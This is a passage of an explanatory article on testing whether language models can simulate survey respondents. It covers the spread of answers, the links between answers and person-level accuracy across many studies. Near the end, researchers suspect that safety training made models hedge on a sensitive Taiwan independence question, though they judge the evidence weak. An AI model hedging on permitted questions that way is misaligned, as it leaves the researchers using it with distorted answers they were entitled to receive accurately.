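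Wang concludes that the model has one expectation for each country and doesn't adjust it for the individual. Even this expectation was useful only for ranking countries. The simulated country averages had about a quarter of the real spread, and all 30 countries scored too high on average. A much simpler method, which predicted each country from its neighbours' average, had a median correlation of 0.55. Its typical error was 5.6% of the scale, compared with Qwen's 18%, and it was closer on 41 of the 42 questions.

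Putting the averages for all countries and questions into one calculation gives a correlation of 0.82, which makes the agreement look far better than it is. The correlation is high mainly because some questions have longer scales than others, and both people and models give higher numbers on a longer scale.

The model also ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions. The most negative correlation, −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11, the scale ran in the opposite direction to the question, and the prompt gave only a range of numbers without explaining which end meant agreement. Naming the two ends in words corrected most of the reversals. A simulated gap with the wrong sign may therefore come from the question's format rather than from how the model represents the groups.

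Within countries, Wang found almost no match between simulated and real individuals. The highest median correlation was 0.028, which Wang compares with 0.210 for a regression on five demographic facts. That comparison is too harsh because the simulator draws an answer for each person, while the regression predicts an average. Drawing squares the correlation, so a perfect simulator with the same five facts would score about 0.210², or 0.044.

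Wang also reports that 95% of the variation within a country was random from one run to the next. A perfect simulator given only those five facts would have a figure of about 96%. The model had more facts, including each person's left-right position, so its correlation should probably have been higher than 0.044. But the low correlation doesn't show that the model ignored its profiles. Comparing the simulated gap between, say, young and old Finns with the real gap would test that more directly.

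### Why small groups are noisy

Estimates of human answers are less certain for smaller groups. In a table from Pew Research Center (2025), the margin of error is 4.2 points for 957 people born in the 1960s and 5.1 points for 599 people born in the 1990s. Because both groups' uncertainty affects the gap between them, the gap's margin is the square root of 4.2² + 5.1², or about 6.6 points. If a simulator's gap differs from the human one by five points, the human data can't show that the simulator is wrong.

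Noise also makes small groups look worse than large ones on average. If the perfect simulator gave one answer for each person in the running example, its overall yes share would typically differ from the human one by about 1.6 points. In a group of 50 people from group A, the typical difference would be 6.4 points. Generating many answers per person reduces the noise from the simulator, but reducing the noise from the human sample requires more respondents. A fair test therefore compares each group's error with the difference that two human samples of that size would show.

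Choosing groups because their answers look unusual adds another bias. Some will look unusual only by chance, and a simulator would be marked down for failing to reproduce those chance differences. Doudkin checked for this by recalculating the three groups' human answers from a random half of their members. The national figures still had a lower error than the panel, 6.97 points against 7.52.

In the study of policy opinions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's median error on Black Republicans was 27.3 points. With 121 people in the group, chance would account for about four points, so most of the error is real. Shor and colleagues conclude that models do much worse on rare groups, but in their figures for this model, party seems to matter more than rarity. The error was 28.8 points for White Republicans, although there were 4,156 of them, compared with 14.8 for Black independents and 14.1 for White independents.

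On a different measure, the model did do worse for the rare group. It correctly predicted which side the majority took on 25 of the 30 questions for White Republicans, but on only 15 for Black Republicans, no better than chance.

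## Do simulated answers vary as much as human ones?

Suppose a survey asks how far people agree with a statement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Humans split 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% across the options, while a simulated sample splits 0%, 10%, 80%, 10% and 0%. Both samples average 3, but a fifth of the humans strongly agree or strongly disagree, and nobody in the simulated sample does.

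### Measuring the spread

The **variance ratio** is the variance of the simulated answers divided by the variance of the human answers. Here the human variance is 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.2 and the simulated variance is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, so the ratio is one sixth. A ratio below 1 means that the simulated answers vary too little, and a ratio above 1 means that they vary too much.

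Many papers report the **ratio of standard deviations** instead. It is the square root of the variance ratio, so the same sample scores 0.41, which makes the gap look much less serious.

**Entropy** measures how evenly answers spread over the options, whatever their order:

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when all the options are equally common. Dividing by that maximum, which is log₂ 5 for five options, gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. The simplest check is to count the options that some humans chose and no simulated person did. A small sample can miss an option by chance, since one with a true share of 1% goes unused in about a third of samples of 100.

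| | Humans (10/20/40/20/10) | Clustered (0/10/80/10/0) | Polarised (50/0/0/0/50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Variance ratio | 1 | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 1 | 0.41 | 1.83 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Options never used | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The polarised sample has more than three times the variance of the human sample but less than half its entropy, so a researcher needs at least one measure of each kind.

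### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4

In *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer as each of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies and rate groups such as liberals and Muslims from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Even at a temperature of 1, the simulated ratings were on average only 40% as variable as the real ones. The researchers also ran a shorter prompt in April 2023 and again in July under the same model name. In July the coldest ratings were warmer, so the answers varied less.

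*ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5's answers also varied less than people's when it answered World Values Survey questions as Americans. On two questions about income inequality, the standard deviations of its answers were 44% and 46% of the human ones. On each of four questions about gender roles, its most common answer matched the most common human answer, but it gave that answer almost every time.

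Much newer models have the same problem. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) gave GPT-5.4 profiles of 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey, with 14 facts about each person. At a temperature of 1, the model answered each of 27 questions 30 times per profile. Eight questions were about the effects of immigration, and 19 asked how justifiable things like theft or divorce are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

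The simulated answers had a smaller spread than the human ones on every question. On average, they kept 24% of the human standard deviation. On eight questions, all 60,360 simulated answers were identical. These are the results for four of the questions about right and wrong, when the model answered the whole questionnaire at once:

| How justifiable is it? | Human average | Simulated average | Human standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation | Share of variance kept |
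|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.10 | 3.17 | 1.05 | 11% |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 4.20 | 2.99 | 1.96 | 43% |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.33 | 2.99 | 0.69 | 5% |
| Theft | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0 | 0% |

The average for euthanasia is almost exactly right, although about nine-tenths of the variance is missing.

The headline figure of 24% refers to standard deviation. A question that keeps 24% of its standard deviation keeps only about 6% of its variance, because 0.24² is 0.058. The average variance ratio over all 27 questions is higher, about 10%, because a few questions kept far more spread than the rest. One of these was the homosexuality question. Lam and colleagues write that it preserved 70% and 66% of the variance in their two versions, but those are ratios of standard deviations, and the shares of variance are 48% and 43%.

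The simulated averages weren't especially accurate either. They differed from the human averages by about 0.4 standard deviations, which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful. A second sample of 2,012 Singaporeans would typically differ from the first by about 0.03 standard deviations.

The study mainly compared two ways of asking. In slow sampling, the researcher sends a few questions at a time and repeats the profile each time, while fast sampling puts the whole questionnaire in one prompt. Fast sampling took an estimated 50 hours instead of 335, cost half as much, and produced averages slightly closer to the human ones. The standard deviations under the two methods were 23% and 24% of the human one, so asking questions separately does not seem to cause the narrower spread of answers.

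The two studies asked different questions of different populations, and Bisbee and colleagues' profiles included party and ideology, which strongly predict how Americans feel about liberals. The drop from 40% to 24% therefore does not show that models have become narrower since 2023. But researchers can now say more about what causes the narrowness.

### Noodles

Moon and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment on instant-noodle purchases. Even models that tracked the differences between promotions did not reproduce the spread of quantities bought or the extremes.

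A simulation can match the average human answer and still get the distribution of answers wrong. Moon and colleagues showed this with a predictor that gives every shopper the human average for that promotion. Its Wasserstein distance from the human answers is 2.67 packs, compared with 0.64 for a predictor that uses the overall human distribution for every promotion. Eight of the ten models had distances between these two values, and the other two did worse than the predictor that gives everyone the average.

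Qwen3-VL-8B is the clearest case of a model whose answers vary too little. Its averages were closer to the human averages than any other model's, off by 0.73 packs, but its distance from the human distribution was 1.81. For some other models, wrong averages seem to explain most of the distance. GPT-5.2's averages, for example, were off by 1.90 packs, and its distance was 1.97.

In brand choice, a predictor that gave only the most common answer, assigning every shopper the most popular brand for each promotion, was further from the distribution of human choices (Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.216) than one that ignored the promotion (0.074).

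### Variation between profiles and within them

In the running example, the human variance of 0.24 is the sum of 0.20 within profiles and 0.04 between them, by the law of total variance. A simulator such as the mode predictor can nearly match this total while getting both parts wrong.

To separate the two parts in a simulator, a researcher can ask the same question many times for each profile. The variance among the repeated answers is the variation within profiles, and the variance of the profile averages is the variation between them. With few repeats, chance differences inflate the variance of the averages. In the running example, ten answers per profile would add 0.20/10 = 0.02 to the between-profile variance of 0.04, and the researcher has to subtract that 0.02.

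Real people usually answer only once, and few have the same long profile, so researchers use a regression to estimate how much of the variance in human answers the profile explains. They can then check whether the profile predicts simulated answers about as well as it predicts human ones. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) derives this check from the idea of a respondent as a random draw. In the running example, group membership explains 17% of the variance in human answers and 100% of the variance in the mode predictor's answers.

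Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found this kind of imbalance in real models. In each of three pairs, they compared a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a post-trained version, which has also learned to follow instructions. The models answered 59 Pew questions on economic issues in their own words, as members of groups such as Democrats or people with high incomes. Another model then sorted the replies into Pew's answer options.

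The post-trained models produced differences between groups about twice as large as the human ones, and the base models produced differences about 70% as large. The post-trained models' replies were 8 to 14 times more alike in wording. Their simulated people therefore differed too much between groups and too little within them, which would also produce the near-universal answers that Pew saw in its test of digital twins.

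### Training that concentrates the answers

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed one model through its training to find where the spread disappeared. The test used 10,000 answers from the World Values Survey in 12 countries, with a profile of about 60 words for each person. These are the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and for Tulu 3, a series of models made by training it further:

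| Stage | Exact matches with people's answers | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After training on example instructions and replies | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After training on preferred replies | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| Preferred-replies version, trained further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 |

The first training stage halved the spread of the simulated answers and barely improved accuracy. The spread shrank more for non-Western countries. In the base model, the ratio of simulated to human standard deviation was the same for the five Western countries as for the other seven, but after the first stage it was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others. In the version trained on survey answers, Nigeria's ratio was 0.11, which means the simulated answers had about 1% of the variance of the human ones.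 That version answered "never justifiable" for every simulated person asked whether a man may beat his wife, although the average human answer in Kenya was 3.44 out of 10.

*Answering the persona, not the person* cautions that low diversity doesn't prove that training with human feedback, which people often blame, caused this narrowing. In the Tulu series, most of the loss of diversity came before any training on preferences. But this is a single family of models, and the base model received its prompt as plain text while the others received theirs as a chat, so the format may account for part of the change.

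Training on survey data doesn't necessarily help. In one experiment, Ziaei trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with a reward equal to the share of people in the country who had given the same answer. The ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21. The average reward equals the model's expected agreement with people in that country, which is highest when the model always gives the most common answer.

*SimBench* (2025) compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning helped on questions where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank as they disagreed more and disappeared at a normalised entropy of around 0.8, above which tuning did harm. The 10/20/40/20/10 split has a normalised entropy of 0.91, so it falls in the range where tuning does harm.

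### Narrowing by the researcher

Some of the narrowing comes from how researchers collect the answers. A temperature of 0 removes almost all the variation among answers from the same profile. Bisbee and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 1, and the spread of answers shrank each time they lowered the temperature.

Keeping the most common of several answers, as Huang and Lee did, has a similar effect. If a model with the right probabilities for groups A and B answered five times for each person and the researcher kept the majority answer, 94% of group A and 32% of group B would say yes, instead of 80% and 40%. Averaging 30 answers for each person would be worse still, cutting the variance from 0.24 to about 0.05.

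A profile with few facts about a person doesn't narrow the answers by itself, though it is often blamed too. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites work by Hu and Collier, who found that facts such as gender, age and education explained less than 10% of the variance in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. But the perfect simulator knows only a person's group, and its answers still vary as much as human ones.

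A simulator that gives each profile the average answer of people who fit it keeps only the variance that the profile explains. With less than 10% explained, its answers have under 32% of the human standard deviation. Ziaei calculates a similar figure, 0.31, for the best possible single-answer predictor using the 60-word profiles. GPT-5.4 kept 24% of the standard deviation in Singapore, about what such a predictor would keep if the 14 facts explained 6% of the variance, but the published totals aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

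More detail would help a simulator of this kind, but it hasn't reliably solved the problem in practice. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed nine papers that measured variance, and only two found it comparable to human variance. Both used demographic profiles, but so did some of the studies that found too little variance, and the most detailed profiles in the review also produced a narrow range of answers.

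Asking a model to reason first may narrow its answers further. Moon and colleagues had models write background assumptions about each shopper before answering, and the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers rose from 0.264 to 0.286, or to 0.290 with more structured reasoning. They suggest that the reasoning commits the model to one justification. But the effect was small, and *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found no significant difference in diversity between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning.

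### Why a higher temperature does not fix it

Raising the temperature has had little effect on how much some models' answers vary. Going from 0 to 1 moved Ziaei's ratio from 0.50 to 0.51 for the version of Tulu trained on survey answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues ran their post-trained models at 1.5, and the replies were still far too alike. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that higher temperatures increased the variance but also produced more invalid answers, and that the small model Phi-3 still varied too little when it answered from profiles. Bisbee and colleagues got gibberish or answers in the wrong format at temperatures above 1.

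Raising the temperature sometimes helps. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, it spread out the simulated decisions in an inventory experiment and brought their distribution closer to the human one. But the overall distribution can improve while the mixture of variation behind it is still wrong.

Suppose that a post-trained model gives yes a probability of 99% for group A and 1% for group B. Raising the temperature has this effect:

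| Temperature | Yes in group A | Yes in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 98 points |
| 2 | 91% | 9% | 82 points |
| 3.3 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 11.3 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Humans | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

A temperature of 3.3 is right for group A and 11.3 is right for group B, so no single setting works for both. Raising the temperature adds randomness within each group and shrinks the difference between the groups. The overall yes share is 50% at every temperature, so the variance ratio is always 1.04 and doesn't reveal these errors.

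The randomness added by a higher temperature also has no connection to a particular person. Two people with the same profile may disagree because one lost a job or cared for a dying parent, and if their views are settled, they will still disagree next week. A simulated person at a high temperature may switch sides when asked again. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and a model interpret words such as "only", describes variation between runs of a model as noise around one fixed judgement. The model in that study gave the highest rating on every trial with "only", even at a temperature of 1.

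Random noise also weakens the links between a person's answers. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), raising the temperature above the default moved the correlations between questionnaires further from the human ones in all three models tested.

Temperature can also change the average answer (*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, 2026). If a model gives options scored 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the average is 1.70. It falls to 1.45 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 1.85 at 2. A researcher who adjusts the temperature until the variance looks right may therefore make a correct average wrong.

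### Too much variance

Simulated answers can also vary too much. In Ziaei's study, the base model's answers had 1.22 times the standard deviation of the human answers, or about 1.5 times the variance. The model ran at a temperature of 0, so nearly all of this spread came from differences between profiles. It had the smallest Wasserstein distance from the human distributions of any model in the study, but its answers differed from each person's own by 1.12 scale steps on average, compared with 0.93 for the first instruction-tuned version. Huang and Lee's variance ratios fell on both sides of 1, from 0.24 to 1.64.

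*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) tested whether simulated preferences could guide design decisions and found that the model overstated support for unpopular options. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 did not correct this. If a model gives several options nearly equal probabilities, a modest cut in temperature leaves them nearly equal.

More mistakes can also improve a simulator's variance ratio. Ziaei replaced about 5% of the survey-trained Tulu model's answers with those of the much less accurate Qwen model. The ratio of standard deviations rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and the Wasserstein distance improved slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. But the share of exact matches fell from 58.3% to 57.0%, and Nigeria's ratio reached only 0.36.

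## Do a simulated person's answers fit together?

Suppose the 1,000 people answer two yes/no questions: should the government spend more on schools, and should it spend more on hospitals? On each question, 80% of group A and 40% of group B say yes. People who want one kind of spending tend to want the other, even within the same group. A simulator can get the yes share right for both questions, in both groups, and still produce the wrong combinations:

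| | Yes to both | Schools only | Hospitals only | No to both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 500 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 0.58 |
| Perfect simulator, one question at a time | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.17 |
| Marginal copier | 360 | 240 | 240 | 160 | 0 |
| Mode predictor | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 1 |

The first three rows all have 600 yes answers to each question. But a party that used the perfect simulator to count the people who oppose both kinds of spending would get 200 instead of 300.

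The error comes from asking the questions separately. Each prompt contains the profile and one question, so the model can't see the simulated person's answer to the other question. Among simulated people with the same profile, the two answers are therefore independent. In group A, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of simulated people say yes to both, compared with 70% of real people. In group B, 16% of simulated people do, compared with 30% of real people.

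Covariance, which measures how far two answers rise and fall together, splits in the same way as variance:

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | profile)] + Cov(E[X | profile], E[Y | profile])

In the human data, the total link between the two answers is 0.14, of which 0.10 comes from links among people with the same profile and 0.04 from differences between the groups. Separate prompts keep only the 0.04. A longer profile would recover more of the link, but to recover all of it, the profile would have to account for everything that ties the two answers together.

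The alternative is to show the model the simulated person's earlier answers or put the whole questionnaire in one prompt. The answers can then depend on each other, though the dependence may still be too weak or too strong.

### Measuring the link

The **odds ratio** for two yes/no questions is the number of people who answered yes to both times the number who answered no to both, divided by the number who said yes to only the first times the number who said yes to only the second. It is 500 × 300 / (100 × 100) = 15 for the human answers, 2 for the perfect simulator's answers, and 1 for unrelated answers.

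**Cramér's V** works for any list of options. It compares each count with the count to expect if the answers were unrelated, which here is the marginal copier's row:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1))), where χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Here n is the number of people and k is the number of options in the question with fewer of them. The human answers give a χ² of 340 and a V of 0.58. V runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't show the direction of the relationship. If every hospital answer were reversed, people who wanted more for schools would tend to want less for hospitals, and V would still be 0.58.

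Total variation distance can also be calculated for combinations of answers. It is 20% for the perfect simulator asked one question at a time and 28% for the marginal copier. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) suggests comparing such a figure with the distance for a sample that has the right totals but no links between variables, and with the distance that random sampling alone would produce. In the example, these are 28% and about 2% (for 1,000 people). The perfect simulator's 20% is much closer to the first.

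### Eleven real answers and one simulated one

Argyle and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in their Study 3. They chose a dozen items from the 2016 American National Election Studies, including age, churchgoing, ideology and vote, and kept the 1,782 of 4,270 respondents who had complete data. GPT-3 predicted each respondent's answer to each item from their real answers to the other eleven. They calculated Cramér's V for each pair of items twice, once between the human answers to both and once between the human answer to one and GPT-3's answer to the other.

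GPT-3's V typically differed from the human V by about 0.055 in either direction, which is about a third of the average human V of 0.16. Individual differences ranged from −0.241 to 0.168. Argyle and colleagues called the correspondence stunning, and GPT-3's V was on average only 0.026 below the human V, but positive and negative differences cancel in that average.

Even that figure makes GPT-3 look better than it should, because it includes pairs that involve age. With about 70 possible ages and 1,782 people, chance alone gives a V of about 0.2 between age and any other variable. The human values for age were all between 0.18 and 0.25, and so were nearly all of GPT-3's, but almost any simulator that varied its answers would give similar values for these pairs. Without the age pairs, the typical difference is about 0.06 and the average human V is 0.15.

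GPT-3 understated some associations that matter for political research. Cramér's V between ideology and churchgoing was 0.28 among the humans, but 0.07 when GPT-3 supplied the churchgoing answer and 0.12 when it supplied the ideology. The V between interest in politics and discussing politics was 0.40 among the humans and 0.16 or 0.28 with GPT-3, depending on which answer it supplied.

V also adjusts for how common each answer is, so it doesn't show when the totals are wrong. GPT-3 made 76% of the sample male when the real figure was 48%, and gave a graduate degree to 0.2% of people when 20% had one. At a temperature of 0.001, the links between answers became too strong on average, like the mode predictor's, and one V was 0.70 too high.

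The study's main limit is that one answer in each pair was real. Argyle and colleagues also compared the simulated answers with each other and found a similar, noisier pattern, but GPT-3 had generated each of those from a real person's other answers, so no respondent was simulated entirely. A company that starts with age, sex and party and generates a hundred answers has no real answers to keep the rest consistent.

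### Correlations between group averages

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested fully simulated answers to World Values Survey questions. It used ten groups, such as women, Germans and conservatives, and drew 500 answers per group to each question. It averaged each group's answers to each question, then correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups. Finally, it correlated the simulated correlations with the human ones.

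The small model Phi-3 scored 0.158 when a prompt told it which group to represent. OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 each trained on Reddit posts by members of one group, scored 0.090, although it matched the answers to single questions better. Two random halves of the human sample scored 0.999 against each other.

A low score on this test indicates a problem, but a high score is only weak evidence that a simulated person's answers fit together. The test uses only group averages, so in the school and hospital example it measures the 0.04 but not the 0.10. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling each question's answers among the people in a group leaves the score unchanged. Shuffling the human data this way would fill each row with different people's answers, and the score would still be a perfect 1.

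### The distance to the nearest simulated person

Kumagae (of the Japanese advertising group Hakuhodo DY) and Kaneko therefore compare each person's full set of answers. With their measure, the **respondent coverage gap**, they check whether each real person has a close counterpart in the simulated sample.

One test represents each person, human or simulated, as a list of 100 answers. The distance between two people is the average difference over the questions both answered. On a scale, the difference is how far apart the two answers are, divided by the length of the scale. For unordered options, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't. The test measures the distance from each human to the nearest simulated person and takes the 95th percentile, which only the worst-matched 5% of humans exceed. The gap is that figure divided by the 95th percentile of the distances from each human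 to the nearest other human. If the two figures were 0.30 and 0.25, the gap would be 1.2.

A second sample of real people should score about 1, and it scored 1.001 on the World Values Survey and 1.000 on the American National Election Studies.

They sorted the American respondents to both surveys into cells of at least 100 people who shared up to eight facts, such as sex and age. Each model then simulated 100 people per cell, answering one question at a time in random order, with up to three of that person's earlier answers in the prompt. This took 13 million calls per model. These are the average scores, with a second figure for each survey after Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers so that every question matched the human shares in the cell:

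| | World Values Survey | Adjusted | Election Studies | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | | 1.25 | |
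| Two types of respondent | 1.11 | | 1.14 | |
| Copula | 1.04 | | 1.09 | |
| Second human sample | 1.00 | | 1.00 | |

The methods in the last four rows need no language model. The independent-draws method samples each answer separately from the human shares in the cell, which is equivalent to asking the perfect simulator one question at a time. The next method sorts people into two types, each with its own answer shares. The copula draws one random number per question, with the same pairwise correlations as the human answers, then converts the numbers into answers whose shares match the human ones.

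All six models did worse than independent draws on both surveys. After the adjustment they did slightly better, so their answers contain some real links between questions. But the copula, which uses only pairwise links, was closer to the human sample every time.

The statistical methods had an advantage because they were fitted to the same people they were scored on. When Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to other people from the same cells, the copula's score on the World Values Survey rose from 1.05 to 1.09. The language models still scored worse than every statistical method, except that Llama roughly tied with independent draws on the Election Studies.

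Measuring instead from each simulated person to the nearest human shows how the models fail. Llama scored 0.72 on the World Values Survey, meaning its simulated people cluster around typical respondents and leave unusual ones without a close match. Qwen scored 1.21 on the Election Studies because some of its simulated people had combinations of answers far from those of anyone in the human sample.

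None of the obvious fixes made a model perform as well as the copula. Changing the temperature between 0.1 and 1.5 moved a model's score by at most 0.033. Showing the model all of a person's earlier answers lowered the gap for every model on both surveys, bringing Gemma's to 1.11 on the World Values Survey. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the smaller models in their families in three of four comparisons, but their simulated people clustered more around typical people. With 10,000 simulated people per cell instead of 100, the three open-weight models that Kumagae and Kaneko tried scored 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws reached 1.00.

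The 95th percentile emphasizes people who are hard to match. At the median, three of the models beat independent draws on the World Values Survey, so a user interested only in typical respondents might rank the methods differently. The score also doesn't identify which combinations of answers are wrong.

### Asking in a different order

A model that uses a person's earlier answers can also give contradictory results when the question order changes. Suppose it gives a 60% chance of yes on schools and, for someone who has said yes, an 80% chance of yes on hospitals. Then 48% of simulated people say yes to both. Now suppose it starts with hospitals and gives a 60% chance of yes, then a 70% chance of yes on schools for someone who has said yes. Then 42% say yes to both, and no single population can match both figures.

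Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested whether answers fit together in Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each answer option. They used Pew questions with linked human answers. In one test, they started with the real shares of people with and without investments, then had Jev supply the probabilities for credit-card debt and a car loan, in both orders. Another test used questions about race relations. They multiplied the probabilities instead of drawing simulated people, so no sampling error entered the comparison.

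Reversing the order moved 8.8% of the simulated population to a different combination of answers in the debt case and 11.9% in the race case. The distance between the two simulated populations can't exceed the sum of their distances from the real one, so at least one of them must be off by at least half the distance between them, which is 4.4% for debt and 6.0% for race.

Researchers can run this check before they have any human answers to the later questions, but passing it is weak evidence that the simulated answers are accurate. In the race case, the actual errors were 30.7% in one order and 24.2% in the other, several times the minimum. Asking the two later questions separately, which gives the same result in either order, still produced an error of 23.1%.

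Real people's answers also depend on question order, as the Cold War experiment on reporters showed, so an order effect alone doesn't make simulated answers unrealistic. But a survey produces one set of answer combinations, so two simulated populations with different combinations can't both match it.

The debt case shows why an overall distance can be a poor guide for a particular use. Using the generated debt answer to predict the car loan reduced the total variation distance from 15.3% to 13.5%. But only 16.1% of the simulated population had both debts, against 28.0% of real respondents. If the two debts were unrelated among people with the same investment answer, the share in the human data would be 21.2%, so even the perfect simulator, asked about each debt separately, would have come closer to the real share.

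Giving a model someone's real answer to one question can also improve its forecast of another answer while distorting the link between the two. Jev forecast people's views on corporate profits better when it was given their answers on whether the economic system was fair. But it overstated the link between the two answers, with an odds ratio of 9.9 in its forecasts and 6.7 among the respondents. For two questions about the year 2050, on race relations and public education, it understated the link, with an odds ratio of 2.6 in its forecasts and 7.5 among respondents.

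Wu and Xiao tested one version of one model on 20 questions they picked themselves, so their results can't show how often such errors occur.

### Which uses need the right combinations

A client who wants one result per question, such as an approval rating or the most popular of five brands, doesn't need each simulated person's answers to fit together. A researcher who compares groups on a single question doesn't need this either, because the real survey supplies the mix of profiles and only the answer is simulated. Subgroup accuracy is enough for these comparisons, and for a regression of one simulated answer on the profile.

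Joint accuracy matters whenever a calculation uses two simulated answers from the same person. Examples include counting voters who want both lower taxes and more spending, dividing customers into segments, and regressing one attitude on another.

Answers also need to fit together when a researcher combines them into a single score on an attitude scale. Suppose the score is the number of yes answers to ten questions, and each pair of questions is linked in the same way as the schools and hospitals questions. The average score is 6 both for the real people and for the perfect simulator asked one question at a time, but the variance is 15 for the people and only 6 for the simulator. A public with many committed supporters and opponents of government spending would therefore look much more moderate than it is.

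In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that covers several of these uses. It compares simulated data with seven real surveys on five kinds of statistical pattern, from the distribution of one answer to the sequence of events in a life. They tested 15 models and found weaknesses when the profiles contained little information. They also found preliminary evidence that training a model for the subject helps.

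The same division between uses appears in medicine. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data for Patients with Hip Fracture* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash generated individual patient records from summary statistics. The records matched the supplied averages to varying degrees, but their correlations and regression results were wrong. The researchers consider such data useful for writing analysis code and for teaching, but unsuitable for estimating effects or studying subgroups.

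When only the totals are trustworthy, a researcher can still report a range for a combination of answers. If 60% say yes to schools and 60% to hospitals, between 20% and 60% must say yes to both. In Wu and Xiao's debt case, the range was 0% to 40.6%, which is too wide for a lender, but the totals can't support a more precise estimate.

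## What can individual records still test?

A researcher who has each respondent's real answers can compare them with the simulated ones, person by person. Tests of totals, groups and spread don't use this pairing. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* argues that such tests therefore miss the main question, which is whether the answer a model gives for someone has anything to do with that person.

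### The case for testing individuals

They worry that a model can score well on a comparison of distributions by reproducing general patterns of opinion. They are right about totals, as we saw with the marginal copier, and subgroup tests catch the copier only if the researcher checks the right groups. A comparison with individuals doesn't depend on that choice. In the running example, the copier agrees with 52% of people and the perfect simulator with 60%, and a researcher would see this difference even without knowing that groups A and B existed.

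Individual answers are also harder for a model to get right from memory, because published totals don't show who gave which answer. The Taiwanese study relies on this because its prompts told the models what share of the population had chosen each answer, which would have made a test of the totals worthless. A model using only those shares can't predict individual answers more accurately than one that always guesses the most common answer.

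The data came from a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's elections in January 2024. The researchers gave each model five demographic facts about a respondent and the respondent's answers to 28 questions, then asked for the answers to 14 hidden questions. Every hidden question had at least one visible question on a related subject, such as trust in a different institution. The researchers chose which questions to hide before they ran any model, so they couldn't favor ones that turned out to be easy.

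The overall scores, 52% for the best language model and 58% for the best statistical model (a random forest trained on other respondents' answers), conceal large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Answer options | Average of three language models | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 5 | 67% | 66% |
| Trust in institutions | 4 | 60% | 64% |
| Relations with China | 3 | 59% | 71% |
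| Economic outlook | 5 | 44% | 52% |
| Independence or unification | 11 | 23% | 56% |

The last row is the best argument for keeping individual records. The random forest had the same profile as the language models and was right more than twice as often, so the profile contained information that the models failed to use. A test of totals could not have shown this. The researchers suspect that the 11-point scale was hard for the models, and perhaps that safety training made them hedge on a sensitive subject. The evidence for hedging is weak, since removing the safety training raised one model's score on this question and lowered another's.

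The random forest was worse at reproducing the spread of the real answers. Its predictions had 72% of their standard deviation, compared with 84% and 85% for the two most accurate language models. Although the study set out to promote the individual test, the researchers suggest that language models may be preferable where capturing a population's variety matters more than predicting individuals accurately.

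### Which uses need individuals

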